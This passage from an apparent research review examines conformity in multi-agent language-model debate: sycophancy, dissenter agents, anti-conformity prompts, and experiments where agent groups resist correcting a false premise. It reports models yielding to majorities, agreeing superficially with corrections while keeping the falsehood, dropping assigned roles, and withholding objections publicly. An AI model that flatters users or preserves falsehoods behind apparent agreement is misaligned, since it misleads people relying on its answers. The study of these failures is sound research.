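The researchers then added one more participant, who gave a *different* wrong answer. This dissenter made Gemma 2 and Llama 3 noticeably less likely to conform, and had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which already conformed less. Zhu and colleagues also tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's stated belief. Adding a second wrong answer next to the user's wrong belief raised the share of correct answers from 36.8% to 57.8% for Llama-3-8B, and from 74.8% to 87.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. Nearly all the answers that moved away from the user's belief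 became correct, and hardly any switched to the second wrong answer.

In these tests the dissenter supplied no correct information and only broke the unanimity. That was enough because the model could already answer the quiz questions when it was alone. Another of the study's remedies involved no dissent at all. Replacing the participants' separate answers with a single sentence, which said that everyone so far had chosen the same option, also reduced conformity substantially. Some of the majority's influence therefore came from sheer repetition. (All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and are now old.)

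*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested the effect of a dissenter who gives the right answer. The researchers put 400 multiple-choice humanities questions to Llama-3.1-8B, choosing questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability above 80% when alone. The prompt also contained messages from three other models. The researchers use *yielding* to mean shifting from the right answer to the majority's wrong one. They measured it by checking whether the model's internal activity was closer to the pattern that normally goes with the right answer or the pattern that goes with the wrong one. The table shows the results when the messages arrived as part of the user's turn.

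| What the other models' messages contained | Yielding |
|---|---|
| Three arguments for the wrong answer | 75.75% |
| Two for the wrong answer, one good argument for the right one | 5.25% |
| Two for the wrong answer, one weak argument for the right one | 13.75% |
| Two for the wrong answer, the right answer stated without reasons | 13.25% |
| Three for the wrong answer, one argument for the right one | 20.75% |

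Simply stating the right answer achieved most of the reduction in yielding that a full argument did. The dissenter was less effective when the same messages appeared as the model's own earlier turns or as the output of a software tool. Yielding fell from 97.75% to 24.50% in the first format and to 44.25% in the second. When four other models saw three wrong messages and one right one, they yielded on 12.75% of questions if the messages came from the user's turn, but on 60.25% if the messages appeared as the model's own words. This matters for debate because an agent's earlier endorsements of a premise are its own words.

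The fall in yielding from 75.75% to 5.25% could have several causes. Replacing a wrong message with a right one removes a vote for the error, ends the unanimity and shows the model the correct answer. It may also remove the unanimous version's closing statement that all three models agreed. In a version without the models' names, that statement alone raised yielding from 35.75% to 81.00%. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test a dissenter with a different wrong answer, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall came from breaking unanimity.

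Their work on the model's internals suggests that the dissenter protects knowledge the model already has. In a narrow band of middle layers, unanimous pressure weakened the features that are active when the model answers the question alone. Copying the activity from an undisturbed run into the layers just above this band restored about 96% of the probability that the right answer had lost. With a dissenter present, activity in the band stayed close to normal.

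When agents share a false premise, a dissenter has to correct an error they have already accepted. In Hao and colleagues' artificial discussions, where the agent needed correcting, one correct peer among four seldom led it to the right answer. The models and questions differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a lone dissenter is much better at helping a model keep a correct answer than at getting it to change a wrong one. A lone dissenter could still help when a model recognises a premise as false on its own and accepts it only under pressure from its peers.

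### A dissenter in medical discussions

The Catfish Agent in *Silence is Not Consensus* comes closer to a real group discussion, because the other agents can start out wrong and nobody gives it the correct diagnosis. A moderator agent first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced. In a basic case, the Catfish Agent only reviews the moderator's diagnosis. In an intermediate case, it joins a panel of specialists and keeps to an assigned specialty. The panel's discussion ends after a set number of rounds, or sooner if the agents agree or stay silent and two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement. In an advanced case, the Catfish Agent can choose its own medical role and move between teams, whose members have to answer its challenges.

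The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time and tested each version on hard questions from a medical exam, using GPT-4o for every agent. They define *silent agreement* as no agent commenting on the others' diagnoses, and they measured it only in intermediate cases.

| Version | Correct, all cases | Silent intermediate cases | Correct, when the agents did discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
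| Reviews the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
| Joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

Accuracy rose by 14 points, and silence fell from 61.8% to 17.1% of intermediate cases. This is the most encouraging result for dissent without a known answer, because GPT-4o was challenging other copies of GPT-4o. But the counts in the last two columns are small, and the mix of cases varied because the moderator rated them again each time. The test also had no control in which an extra agent only asked the team to keep thinking, so some of the gain could come from the extra reasoning that any interruption would have produced. This happened with the reflection controls described earlier.

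It isn't clear that silence caused the errors, either. In MedAgents, an earlier multi-agent system the researchers examined, the agents were silent on 64.0% of the exam questions and on 61.9% of the questions they got wrong. In a second system, the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%. Silence was about as common among the errors as overall, so making agents talk doesn't by itself make their answers correct.

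The Catfish Agent also did more than break unanimity, because it supplied a new answer. In a published example about a patient with kidney disease, a team was deciding between two similar drugs. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, pointed out that neither drug dealt with the patient's blood pressure and recommended a third one by name. The team switched to that drug. Unlike an agent in the lemon discussion, the Catfish Agent could choose its answer from a printed list of ten options.

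### Telling every agent to resist the majority

Instead of appointing one dissenter, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, instruct every agent to resist conformity. Their prompt warns that some agents may be spreading wrong answers on purpose, and then sets out a procedure:

1. List your own initial reasoning and conclusion.
2. Say which of the other agents reasoned correctly and which made errors, and name each error exactly. The right answer may not be among those given so far.
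3. Check whether you made similar mistakes.
4. State whether you are changing your conclusion, and why.

Agents must not use majority opinion as a reason. If they can't tell for certain whether the others are right, they must keep their own answer.

Two of these rules have opposite effects on a shared false premise. The reminder that the right answer may be missing directs agents to look beyond the answers already proposed, which few debate prompts do. But the rule about keeping one's own answer makes the premise harder to correct, because each agent's answer already assumes it.

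Cui and colleagues describe the intended effect with a formula. The probability that an agent gives response r is proportional to

P_in(r) × exp(β · S(r))

where P_in(r) is the probability that the agent would give r without peer influence, S(r) measures how closely r matches what the other agents have written, and β is the strength of conformity. It is positive by default, and an instruction to be critical can make it negative.

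A negative β pushes an agent away from its peers' answers, but not specifically towards the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent alone would explain the lemon cure by alkalinity 60% of the time, explain it by acidity 35% of the time and reject it 5% of the time. All its peers have said alkalinity, so S is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. With β at −2, the probabilities become 17% for alkalinity, 73% for acidity and 10% for rejection. The chance of rejecting the premise has doubled, but most of the probability lost by alkalinity has gone to acidity, another explanation of the same false claim.

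The second part of the method replaces the final vote with a score. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. In later rounds, an answer earns 20 points from each agent that keeps it and 30 from each agent that switches to it, and it loses 25 for each agent that abandons it. The program divides these gains and losses by 2 in the first round of debate, by 3 in the second and so on. Switching earns more than keeping because agents are supposed to change their minds only for good reason, so a switch should mean that the new answer is better.

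The researchers tested the prompt and the score separately. The table shows average accuracy on sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Most tests used a mix of small and large Qwen models.

| Debate prompt | Final decision | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority vote | 54.06% | 62.71% |
| Resist conformity | Majority vote | 55.73% | 62.50% |
| Ordinary | Score | 61.41% | 69.17% |
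| Resist conformity | Score | 64.43% | 70.42% |

(The two columns cover slightly different sets of questions.) Nearly all the improvement came from the score. With a majority vote, the instruction to resist conformity added 1.7 points after one round and nothing after two. The two-round average combines gains and losses. The instruction raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.0% on one set of arithmetic problems and lowered it from 63.75% to 58.75% on questions about cryptography. With only 80 questions in most sets, differences of this size could be due to chance.

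The score, which helped most here, would do harm if all the agents began with the same error. Suppose four agents start with a wrong answer and three switch to the right one in the first round. The wrong answer starts with 80 points, loses 37.5 for the three departures and gains 10 from the agent that stays, leaving 52.5. The right answer has 45. A majority vote would choose the right answer, but the score keeps the wrong one. If nobody switches in a second round, the right answer takes the lead, with 65 points to about 59. The score helps when first answers tend to be better than later ones, but when all the agents start with the same error, only a later answer can be right.

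One published transcript shows how instructing an agent to find errors can lead it to make one. Agents must decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by shifting each letter back three places, which gives "ENCRYPTED WORD". The agent gets this right under the ordinary prompt. Under the anti-conformity prompt, it reads another agent's correct solution, says the second word should also decode to "ENCRYPTED", and marks the solution as mistaken.

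The effect of an instruction to resist peers can also depend heavily on its wording. Kumarappan and Mujoo told their model to be skeptical of claims about what other models or sources had said, and to verify them with its own reasoning. When three named models agreed on a wrong answer, the instruction cut the rate of yielding from 75.75% to 10.75%, almost as much as a dissenter did. When the wrong answer appeared as a plain statement that didn't mention other models, the rate fell only from 64.00% to 50.25%. The premise in the lemon discussion is also a plain statement, with no agent named as its source.

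### Agents that drop the role

All these methods assume that an agent told to argue a position will do so. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, found that an instruction to debate can make agents less consistent. They gave copies of GPT-3.5 different nationalities and put them in groups of five to discuss survey questions about international relations. The researchers told some groups to collaborate and others to debate and stand firm in their beliefs, and asked every agent privately for its opinion before and after the discussion.

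Agents claimed a nationality other than their own in 3.12% of messages in the debates, compared with 0.26% in the collaborations. After a debate, 15.59% of private opinions were ones the agent had not held before and nobody had expressed in the discussion, compared with 8.85% after a collaboration. The instruction partly worked, since the agent that spoke first was less likely to abandon its original opinion in a debate than in a collaboration.

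Some of the groups that Baltaji and colleagues studied began in complete agreement, like a group with a shared premise. In those groups, 29% of the agents ended the debate with a different opinion from the one they started with. Unanimity is therefore not always stable, even when no member has been told to oppose it. But the questions were matters of opinion with no right answer, so these changes did not correct anything. Some of them may also have been random, because the study had no reflection control.

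Newer models drop their roles for a different reason. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied a system that rates political statements using advocates assigned a critical, balanced or charitable viewpoint. Each advocate receives a fact-check of the statement. Another model, Mistral Large, then reads the advocate's reasoning and judges which viewpoint it really expresses.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was assigned to find the legitimate core of each statement. It reasoned charitably in only 10% of runs with the original prompt, which said that facts always take priority over the role. Dietrich then rewrote the prompt to ask for a charitable reading even when the facts contradicted the statement. With the new prompt, Claude kept the role in 39% of runs on English statements, and whether it did so depended almost entirely on how factual it rated the statement. It kept the role in all 44 runs in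 which it gave a positive rating, in 18 of 35 in which it gave a neutral one, and in none of those in which it judged the statement selectively distorted. Mistral Large kept the role more often, in 67% of runs overall and 31% of those with a negative rating, but in that comparison Mistral also judged its own reasoning.

The critical role failed in the opposite cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash always criticised statements it gave the lowest factual rating, and it criticised 78% of those one step higher. When it rated a statement neutral or better, it didn't keep to the critical role in any of the 56 runs. In two of five runs, it defended the claim, supported by mainstream economists, that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run.

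The advocates gave these ratings themselves, so the ratings show a correlation between role and judgement but don't prove that one causes the other. The pattern still matters for a false premise. An agent that recognises the premise as false may refuse to defend it whatever its role, which would help the group. But an agent that believes the premise may stop attacking it, even if its only job is to attack. A permanent skeptic, like the one in Arman's panel of personas, could then defend the lemon cure or criticise only the details. In Dietrich's system, the advocates received a fact-check that identified doubtful statements. A devil's advocate in a group with a shared false premise can rely only on its own judgement, which it shares with the agents it is supposed to oppose.

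## Does a temporary instruction to dissent make a group give up a false premise?

The most direct test comes from Arman, whose experiment supplied the lemon example. The program announces the truth partway through the discussion, so the agents only have to accept a correction, which is easier than finding one as a devil's advocate relying on its own judgement would have to do. With one model, groups accepted the correction much more often when a notice required a single turn of dissent, but with the other model the notice made no difference.

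### How a discussion runs

Arman wrote 31 false premises on subjects such as biology, history, physics and computer security. One is that lemons cure cancer. Another is that Napoleon was abnormally short and that a complex about his height drove his campaigns. Each premise has a matching correction. The correction for the lemon premise is that oncology experts confirm that lemons contain vitamin C but don't cure cancer, and that patients need clinical treatment.

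1. The shared history opens with the false premise, presented as settled.
2. In turns 0 to 3, five copies of one model discuss it, which adds twenty messages to the history.
3. At the start of turn 4, the program adds the correction to the history.
4. After turn 4 and each later turn, the program checks whether the group has rejected the premise. If it has, the discussion ends and counts as a recovery. Otherwise it continues, up to turn 9.

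A turn counts as a recovery only if it passes two checks. The agents' messages must contain at least two of the three to five keywords that Arman chose for that premise, and a judge (a separate call to gpt-4o-mini) must classify the group as accepting the correction and no longer defending the premise. The keyword check is meant to stop vague agreement from counting.

Arman ran every premise ten times under each condition, which gave 310 discussions per condition. In the baseline, the agents talk without intervention. In a second condition, they keep the five permanent personas described earlier. In the remaining conditions, the program posts a dissent notice, either at random turns or when the agents' messages have become too similar.

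The temporary instruction is the notice described earlier, which requires each agent, for one turn, to name a flaw in the consensus. It contains no facts about the topic, so the program can post the same text in any discussion.

### When the program calls for dissent

To decide when messages are too alike, Arman uses a *Coherence Index*. The program passes the five messages through an encoder and scales each resulting list of numbers to length 1 as a vector. The index for turn *t* is

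CI(t) = 1 / [ (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Eᵢ − Ē‖² + ε ]

where N is the number of agents, Eᵢ is the vector for agent *i*'s message, Ē is the average of the vectors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum measures how far the messages lie from their common centre, so the index rises as they bunch together.

The index is easier to interpret when converted to c, the average cosine similarity between pairs of messages (1 means they point the same way). For five vectors of length 1, and ignoring ε, the average squared distance from the centre equals 0.8 × (1 − c). Before the announcement, the index averaged 13.0 for gpt-4o-mini and 9.8 for gemini-2.5-flash, which correspond to similarities of about 0.90 and 0.87. Each model's messages were therefore close together from the start, as one would expect from copies of the same model discussing a single topic.

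The program compares each new value with the three before it:

Z(t) = (CI(t) − average of the last three values) / (standard deviation of the last three values)

If the last three values were 12.0, 12.5 and 13.0, their average is 12.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. A new value of 13.6 gives Z = 2.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.0 that Arman used for GPT, so the program posts the notice at the start of the next turn. It also posts the notice if the index passes a fixed cap or if a running "readiness" total passes its own limit. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only three values, even a slight rise can trigger the notice after three nearly equal turns.

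With the same threshold, Gemini groups received 1.67 notices per discussion and GPT groups received 1.19. To compare how the models responded to a similar number of notices, Arman raised Gemini's threshold to 4.0, which lowered its rate to 0.90 per discussion.

The program needs three earlier values to calculate Z, so it can first do so at turn 3. The notice then appears at turn 4, together with the correction. Unless the cap or the running total acted sooner, triggered dissent therefore never reached a group before the correction did, whereas the random notices could.

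### How many groups recovered

| Condition | gpt-4o-mini: recovered | Notices per discussion | gemini-2.5-flash: recovered | Notices per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | – | 27.1% | – |
| Dissent at random turns, lower rate | 52.9% | 0.87 | not run | – |
| Dissent at random turns, matched rate | 57.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 1.22 |
| Dissent when messages grow alike | 61.6% | 1.19 | 26.1% | 0.90 |
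| Permanent personas | 35.8% | – | not run | – |

For GPT, triggered dissent raised the recovery rate by 17.7 percentage points. Each discussion has a counterpart in the other conditions, and Arman counted 84 pairs in which the group recovered only with triggered dissent and 29 in which it recovered only without it. If the runs are independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

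Arman detected little benefit from the elaborate timing. Triggered dissent beat random dissent at the matched rate by 4.2 points (53 pairs to 40), and chance would often produce a difference that large (p = .213). The three dissent conditions also rank in order of how many notices the groups received, so the extra notices may account for part of the 4.2 points. But in a separate test with four thresholds and 62 discussions at each, recovery stayed between 53.2% and 59.7% with no steady trend as the notices varied from 0.81 to 1.55 per discussion. Posting the notice at random turns would achieve most of the GPT result.

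Permanent personas lowered recovery by 8.1 points (p = .007). Arman reads this as support for the idea that diversity should be transient. A simpler explanation may be that an agent permanently told to be contrarian can dispute the truth even after the program has announced it. The judge gives one verdict for the whole group, so one or two holdouts could keep a group from counting as recovered. Arman tried the personas only on GPT, so it isn't known whether they would also lower recovery with Gemini.

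GPT's gain also varied by topic. It came mostly from premises that groups seldom rejected without help, and there was little gain on premises they usually rejected anyway. On a few of these easier premises, including one about a penny and one about bats, groups with triggered dissent did slightly worse.

Gemini's groups showed no clear gain from either kind of dissent. With triggered dissent, 46 pairs recovered only with the notice and 49 only without it. With random dissent, 37 pairs fell in each category. The usual formula for paired percentages puts the effect of triggered dissent between a loss of 7 points and a gain of 5, a range that includes a small benefit but excludes one as large as GPT's.

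A clear effect in one model and no clear effect in another don't by themselves establish that the two models differ, so Arman tested the difference directly. The test compares the two splits as ratios, 84 to 29 for GPT (about 2.9) and 46 to 49 for Gemini (about 0.94):

z = [ ln(84/29) − ln(46/49) ] / √(1/84 + 1/29 + 1/46 + 1/49) = 3.79

A z this large corresponds to p < .001. For random dissent, z is 2.94 (p = .003). Both tests treat the 310 discussions in each condition as independent, although they cover only 31 premises, with ten discussions of each. Ten discussions of the lemon cure are likely to go similarly, so these figures understate the uncertainty. Arman acknowledges this and leaves a fuller model for later.

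### New arguments for the same false claim

Gemini's agents did respond to the notice. In the turn after it, the Coherence Index fell by an average of 1.26 for Gemini and 2.16 for GPT, so both models' messages became less similar. The change was small in absolute terms, since a fall of 2.16 from a starting value of 14, for example, would lower the average similarity only from about 0.91 to 0.89. Some of the fall might have happened without the notice, because the program acts just after an unusually high value, and such values tend to be followed by lower ones. Arman acknowledges this and plans to compare these falls with changes at similar moments in the baseline discussions.

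In the lemon discussion, Gemini's agents responded to the instruction to find a flaw by criticizing one another's biological claims. Arman calls this kind of disagreement, which leaves the shared premise intact, *intra-framework dissent*. An agent that writes "the alkalinity story overlooks how the body regulates its own acidity, so the real benefit must be autophagy" (an invented example) has identified a distinct flaw, as instructed, but has not brought the group closer to the truth.

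To measure how common this was, Arman had gpt-4o-mini sort every reply in the turn after a notice into one of three categories. The example sentences are again invented.

| Category | Definition | How it might look in the lemon discussion | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Accepts that the premise is wrong and gives up the mechanism behind it | "Lemons don't cure cancer, and their acidity has no such effect." | 49% | 2% |
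| Reformulated | Acknowledges the correction on the surface but keeps the mechanism in a new form | "Lemons may not be a drug, but they create conditions in which tumours can't survive." | 24% | 94% |
| Pivoted | Neither clearly keeps nor clearly drops the premise | "More research is needed on diet and cancer." | 27% | 4% |

The agents wrote all these replies after the announcement, so they had already seen the correction. Gemini usually agreed with it but kept the false premise. This failure is harder to notice than plain denial because a reply that begins by agreeing with the oncologists can look like progress.

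The percentages come from 75 GPT replies to 15 notices and 85 Gemini replies to 17 notices, all in the first of the ten runs. The five replies to each notice aren't independent, because they come from copies of the same model with the same history. Even so, the gap between 2% and 49% is too wide for a few unusual discussions to explain. Arman didn't classify replies from discussions without a notice, so it's unclear whether the notice made Gemini reformulate more than it otherwise would have, or whether GPT's agents would have conceded about as often without it.

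Arman proposes that researchers report two statistics next to accuracy and variety. The *stance shift* is the change in the group's stance from the turn that set off the notice to the turn that follows it, averaged over notices:

Δs = average of [ s(t+1) − s(t) ]

where s is the group's stance score on the scale from −3 to +3 described earlier. The *premise-preservation rate* is the share of replies after the notice that reformulate the premise, 24% for GPT and 94% for Gemini.

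GPT groups shifted their stance by an average of +4.13 over 15 notices, 13 of which moved the group towards rejecting the premise. Gemini groups shifted by an average of +1.33 over 12 notices, 7 of which moved the group that way. The scale ends at +3, so the GPT groups must have averaged about −1 or lower before the notices, which means they were still defending the premise.

The statistics detect something that a measure of variety misses, but each has a weakness. The largest possible stance shift depends on where a group starts, since a group at −3 can rise by six points and a neutral group by only three. A low premise-preservation rate doesn't mean that the agents gave the premise up, because more than a quarter of GPT's replies neither preserved it nor gave it up. Also reporting the share of replies that gave it up would fix this second weakness.

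Arman also had a more ambitious question, which was whether a spread in what agents write comes with a real change in the group's position. The paper calls this *dispersion–revision coupling*. The experiment can't show that the spread *causes* the change, because the notice orders agents to criticise and may lead them to reconsider the premise directly, with the wider spread of messages as a by-product. An earlier version of the paper made broader claims, which Arman narrowed after reviewers objected.

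### A change of mind, or one obedient turn?

For the first of the ten runs, Arman reports the turn at which each group recovered.

| Model and condition | Recovered, of 31 | At the announcement (turn 4) | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no intervention | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT, triggered dissent | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini, no intervention | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini, triggered dissent | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The announcement prompted most of these 50 recoveries, since 43 came in the same turn. Among GPT groups, it prompted as many recoveries with triggered dissent as without. The two GPT conditions differed only in late recoveries, with six under triggered dissent and one without it. All six came at turns 7 to 9, when notices posted after the announcement could take effect. No Gemini group that still held its premise at turn 4 later gave it up.

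The late GPT recoveries are the best evidence that an instruction to dissent can make a group give up a false premise after resisting a correction. It is unclear whether those groups would have kept rejecting the premise once the instruction lapsed. The notice demands dissent for only one turn, and an agent can comply by repeating the correction, which is still in the history. If enough agents do this, the judge may record a recovery, which ends the discussion before the group has to reject the premise without the instruction.

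Arman's own figures give some reason to doubt that a temporary instruction makes a group give up a false premise. When a notice moved a group towards rejecting the premise, the group's stance returned to near its earlier level within about 1.4 turns for GPT and 1.5 for Gemini. The models differed in how far they moved and in what their agents wrote, but they returned at nearly the same speed.

A stricter rule requires two consecutive turns to reject the premise. Under this rule, the result is in the same direction with one judge but not with the other. The table shows how many of the 31 GPT groups recovered in the first run.

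| Judge and rule | No intervention | Triggered dissent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT judge, one turn | 16 | 21 |
| GPT judge, two turns in a row | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini judge, one turn | 11 | 14 |
| Gemini judge, two turns in a row | 7 | 10 |

Under the GPT judge, the stricter rule reduces the gain from five discussions to one. Under the Gemini judge, the gain is three under either rule. With 31 discussions in each cell, neither result is conclusive. The stricter rule also can't count a group that first rejects the premise at turn 9, because the group has no further turn in which to confirm the rejection. It isn't clear how Arman applied the rule, because the published procedure ends a discussion at its first recovery, which would leave most recovered groups with no second turn to score.

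Ending there also means that a group that has accepted the correction never receives another notice asking it to find a flaw in its now correct consensus. A deployed system that posted such notices would have no way to determine when to stop. Arman's design therefore does not test for the problem seen in *PremiseSQL*, where a prompt that asserted a flaw led models to reject sound questions.

After the announcement, the GPT groups' average stance peaked above +1 and then settled around −1. The Gemini groups' average briefly approached neutral but was back at about −2.5 within two turns. If recovered groups drop out of the averages, the later values mostly describe groups that had not recovered, and they exaggerate how much any one group relapsed.

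The choice of judge seems to matter less for the comparison between models. A judge built on a GPT model might be harsh towards Gemini's writing, so Arman also had a small Gemini model judge the first-run discussions. The Gemini judge was harsher, accepting 9.7% of the Gemini discussions compared with the GPT judge's 21.0%. One person also scored 52 turns without seeing the automatic verdicts and agreed with the GPT judge on 80.8% of them. On the 29 turns where the two judges had disagreed, the person agreed with the GPT judge 65.5% of the time and with the Gemini judge 13.8%. This supports Arman's use of the GPT judge for the main results, but only weakly, because there was a single annotator.

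### What the announcement leaves untested

The experiment's biggest limit is that the program announced the truth, so it tests whether a group accepts a correction and shows little about whether a group can discover an error. In the theory by Hu and colleagues described earlier, the announcement supplies the correct seed that a group with a shared false premise lacks. A group that nobody corrects would presumably recover less often than the 26% or 62% Arman reports, but those rates don't show how much less often.

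Some groups may never have accepted the premise. Before the announcement, Gemini's groups scored close to −3, about the strongest endorsement the scale allows, while GPT's groups averaged near neutral. Across whole discussions, the GPT groups' scores clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the neutral average probably mixes groups that endorsed the premise with groups that had rejected it from the start. The program begins checking for recovery at turn 4, and a group that had never believed in the lemon cure would pass at once. GPT's 43.9% may therefore include groups that never accepted the premise, as well as groups that worked from it and then gave it up.

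This also makes the models harder to compare. Gemini's groups may have ignored the instruction to reconsider because of how the model responds to criticism, or because they were already more committed to their position when the instruction came. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing GPT and Gemini groups that start from the same stance, and Arman's pool of discussions may already contain enough of them to try.

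The experiment also has no single-agent condition. One copy of Gemini that had written four messages in praise of lemons might resist correction as much as five copies do. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the group made correction harder, or that dissent among agents did anything that asking one agent to reconsider would not.

The agents may also have been playing along. Arman wrote the opening prompts to make agents elaborate on the premise, and a model that reads such a prompt as a request for imaginative argument may keep supplying one. Arman raises this as one explanation for Gemini, whose agents may treat "identify a flaw" as an intellectual game. If so, the 94% measures obedience to the opening prompt more than belief in the premise about lemons. But in *Believed but Not Said*, which used a different set-up, agents that had adopted a false answer during a discussion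 kept giving it when asked privately for their own view, so at least some adopted falsehoods are more than a performance.

Other work makes it less surprising that so many groups resisted an explicit correction. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents had to use testimony, some of it false, to work out where an object had ended up. Fewer than 45% of the agents that received both the true and the false account voted for the true one. The false account reached agents that held the true one far more often than the true account reached agents that held the false one (82.87% against 38.31% between the first two rounds).

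The amount of earlier discussion may be part of the reason. At turn 4, one correction comes after twenty messages that may build on the premise. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which hostile agents repeatedly and falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The experimenters took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the question again. With the whole conversation in view, 58% of the answers were still false. Removing the single most influential message reduced this only to 50%, but removing the repeated claims that the experimenters' method identified reduced it to 2% and raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%. A dissent notice adds a message to the history but leaves the earlier repetitions of the premise in place.

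A correction can work better than Arman's did. The one Yu and colleagues sent to every agent also cut the share of false claims that all the agents accepted, from 81.5% to 10.9%. But the claims were about invented products and places, which should be easier to correct than a popular myth from the agents' training data. The acceptance rate without any defence matches the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the result probably applies only to that model.

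Both of Arman's models are small, and by late 2026 they are several generations old. No replication on newer models appears to have been published. The nearest recent work tests whether permission to disagree protects agents from an error they don't yet share. In *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), a committee of models answered hard medical questions after two peers had endorsed the same wrong answer. Permission to dissent cut the committee's adoption of that answer by a factor of five. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that groups gained more from discussion when told not to hold back their objections. In both studies, an agent may already have a sound answer and need only permission to defend it, whereas Arman's Gemini groups had already sided with the false premise for four turns.

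### Hostile turns, unchanged answers

Two studies from autumn 2026 test temporary instructions to dissent on questions without a right answer, so they can't show whether a group corrects an error. They do show how much of the disagreement shows up in the agents' positions.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) includes the solo comparison that Arman's experiment lacks. The researchers gave 25 agents different starting opinions on a contested topic and let them talk for ten rounds. In a parallel run, the same agents saw only their own earlier messages. A separate model scored the stance of each message to measure the spread of positions, whereas Arman's index measures the spread of text. The spread of positions shrank by 44% on average when agents ran alone, and it shrank more in groups in 98 of 108 runs.

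Fadel and colleagues tested three remedies, one of which introduces dissent when an agent has held the same non-neutral position for several rounds. Another model writes an argument for the opposite side, labelled as a devil's-advocate exercise, and the agent answers again. The remedy also merges near-duplicate arguments, brings back views that have almost disappeared, and lets an agent change its position only if it moves the same way whichever side's arguments it reads first. This remedy preserved the most variety. None of the three prevented the collapse, and they mostly delayed it by about one round. Arman's stance shifts lasted roughly as long, though the two studies measured different things and Fadel and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

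Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used newer models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. Committees of two or three debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Each tone instruction, like Arman's notice, applied to one turn only. On friendly turns, Qian told the agent to look for common ground. On hostile turns, Qian told it to stress-test every position, including its own, and described premature consensus as a failure. Neutral turns had no tone instruction.

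Qian then read the same debates at five levels:

- **A.** How far the agent reports agreeing with the message it is answering.
- **B.** How far its text agrees with that message, according to an outside judge that can't see the agent's own report.
- **C.** Whether its answer to the survey question changes from one of its turns to the next.
- **D.** How probable the model makes its earlier answer, and how strongly it endorses its earlier reasoning. Only the two open-weight models allow this measurement.
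- **E.** Whether its last answer differs from its first.

The tone instruction had a large effect at level A. Depending on the committee, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly turns and in 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. The judge's reading of the text matched their reports in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, so the agents were changing what they wrote as well as the label. But the hostility was mild. Copies of one model mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement, and only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement.

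At level C, agents switched answers in only 4.1% to 5.2% of the two-member turns that Qian sampled. At level E, they ended with the answer they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The level E figures pool debates with different mixtures of friendly, neutral and hostile turns, so they don't isolate the effect of hostility.

Qian's supplementary experiment does isolate the effect of opposition. In 300 cases, one agent in a mixed pair was privately instructed to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. Its partner, which had no such instruction, became more combative and reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%. The partner changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in debates without the instruction.

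One published exchange shows how agents can argue this hard and still rarely change their answers. GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both began by completely disagreeing that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under the hostile instruction, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded the second point and rewrote its argument, but both kept their answer. The exchange has the same structure as Gemini's lemon discussion, except that here the conclusion was worth keeping. An unchanged answer to an opinion question isn't a mistake, and many of these agents had agreed from the start, so Qian's low switching rates don't measure how often debate fails to correct an error.

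At level D, Qwen's most likely verdict on its own earlier reasoning changed from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after a peer's pushback, but its chosen answer stayed almost certain. Inkling barely changed on either measure. A much larger change had come earlier, when the agents made their first contributions. Qwen gave its eventual answer a probability of 45.9% after reading only the question, and 93.0% once its own first contribution was part of the discussion. For Inkling the figures were 77.7% and 98.7%. If the same holds for premises, an agent in Arman's experiment would be hard to move well before the truth is introduced at turn 4, because it has written four messages by then.

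When agents reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, they changed their answer every time in committees drawn from a single model or family, and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Each kind of committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. In Qian's example, Terra had classed homosexuality as "not a moral issue", and Inkling pointed out that people reading the survey question would take that answer as an evasion. Terra hadn't considered how the question would ordinarily be read, and it changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Qian suspects that such missing considerations are rare among agents that start from the same prompt and knowledge, and recommends giving committee members different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree.

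## How do unvoiced objections keep a group in error?

A group can stay wrong if an agent with an objection never voices it. An agent is *withholding* when it publicly states the majority's answer but gives a different one when asked in private. The other agents read only the public messages, so a withheld objection can't change their answers, and the public message adds one more endorsement of the error. A mathematical model by Mansuri and colleagues shows how much withholding can occur before the group can no longer correct itself.

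### A model with private beliefs and public statements

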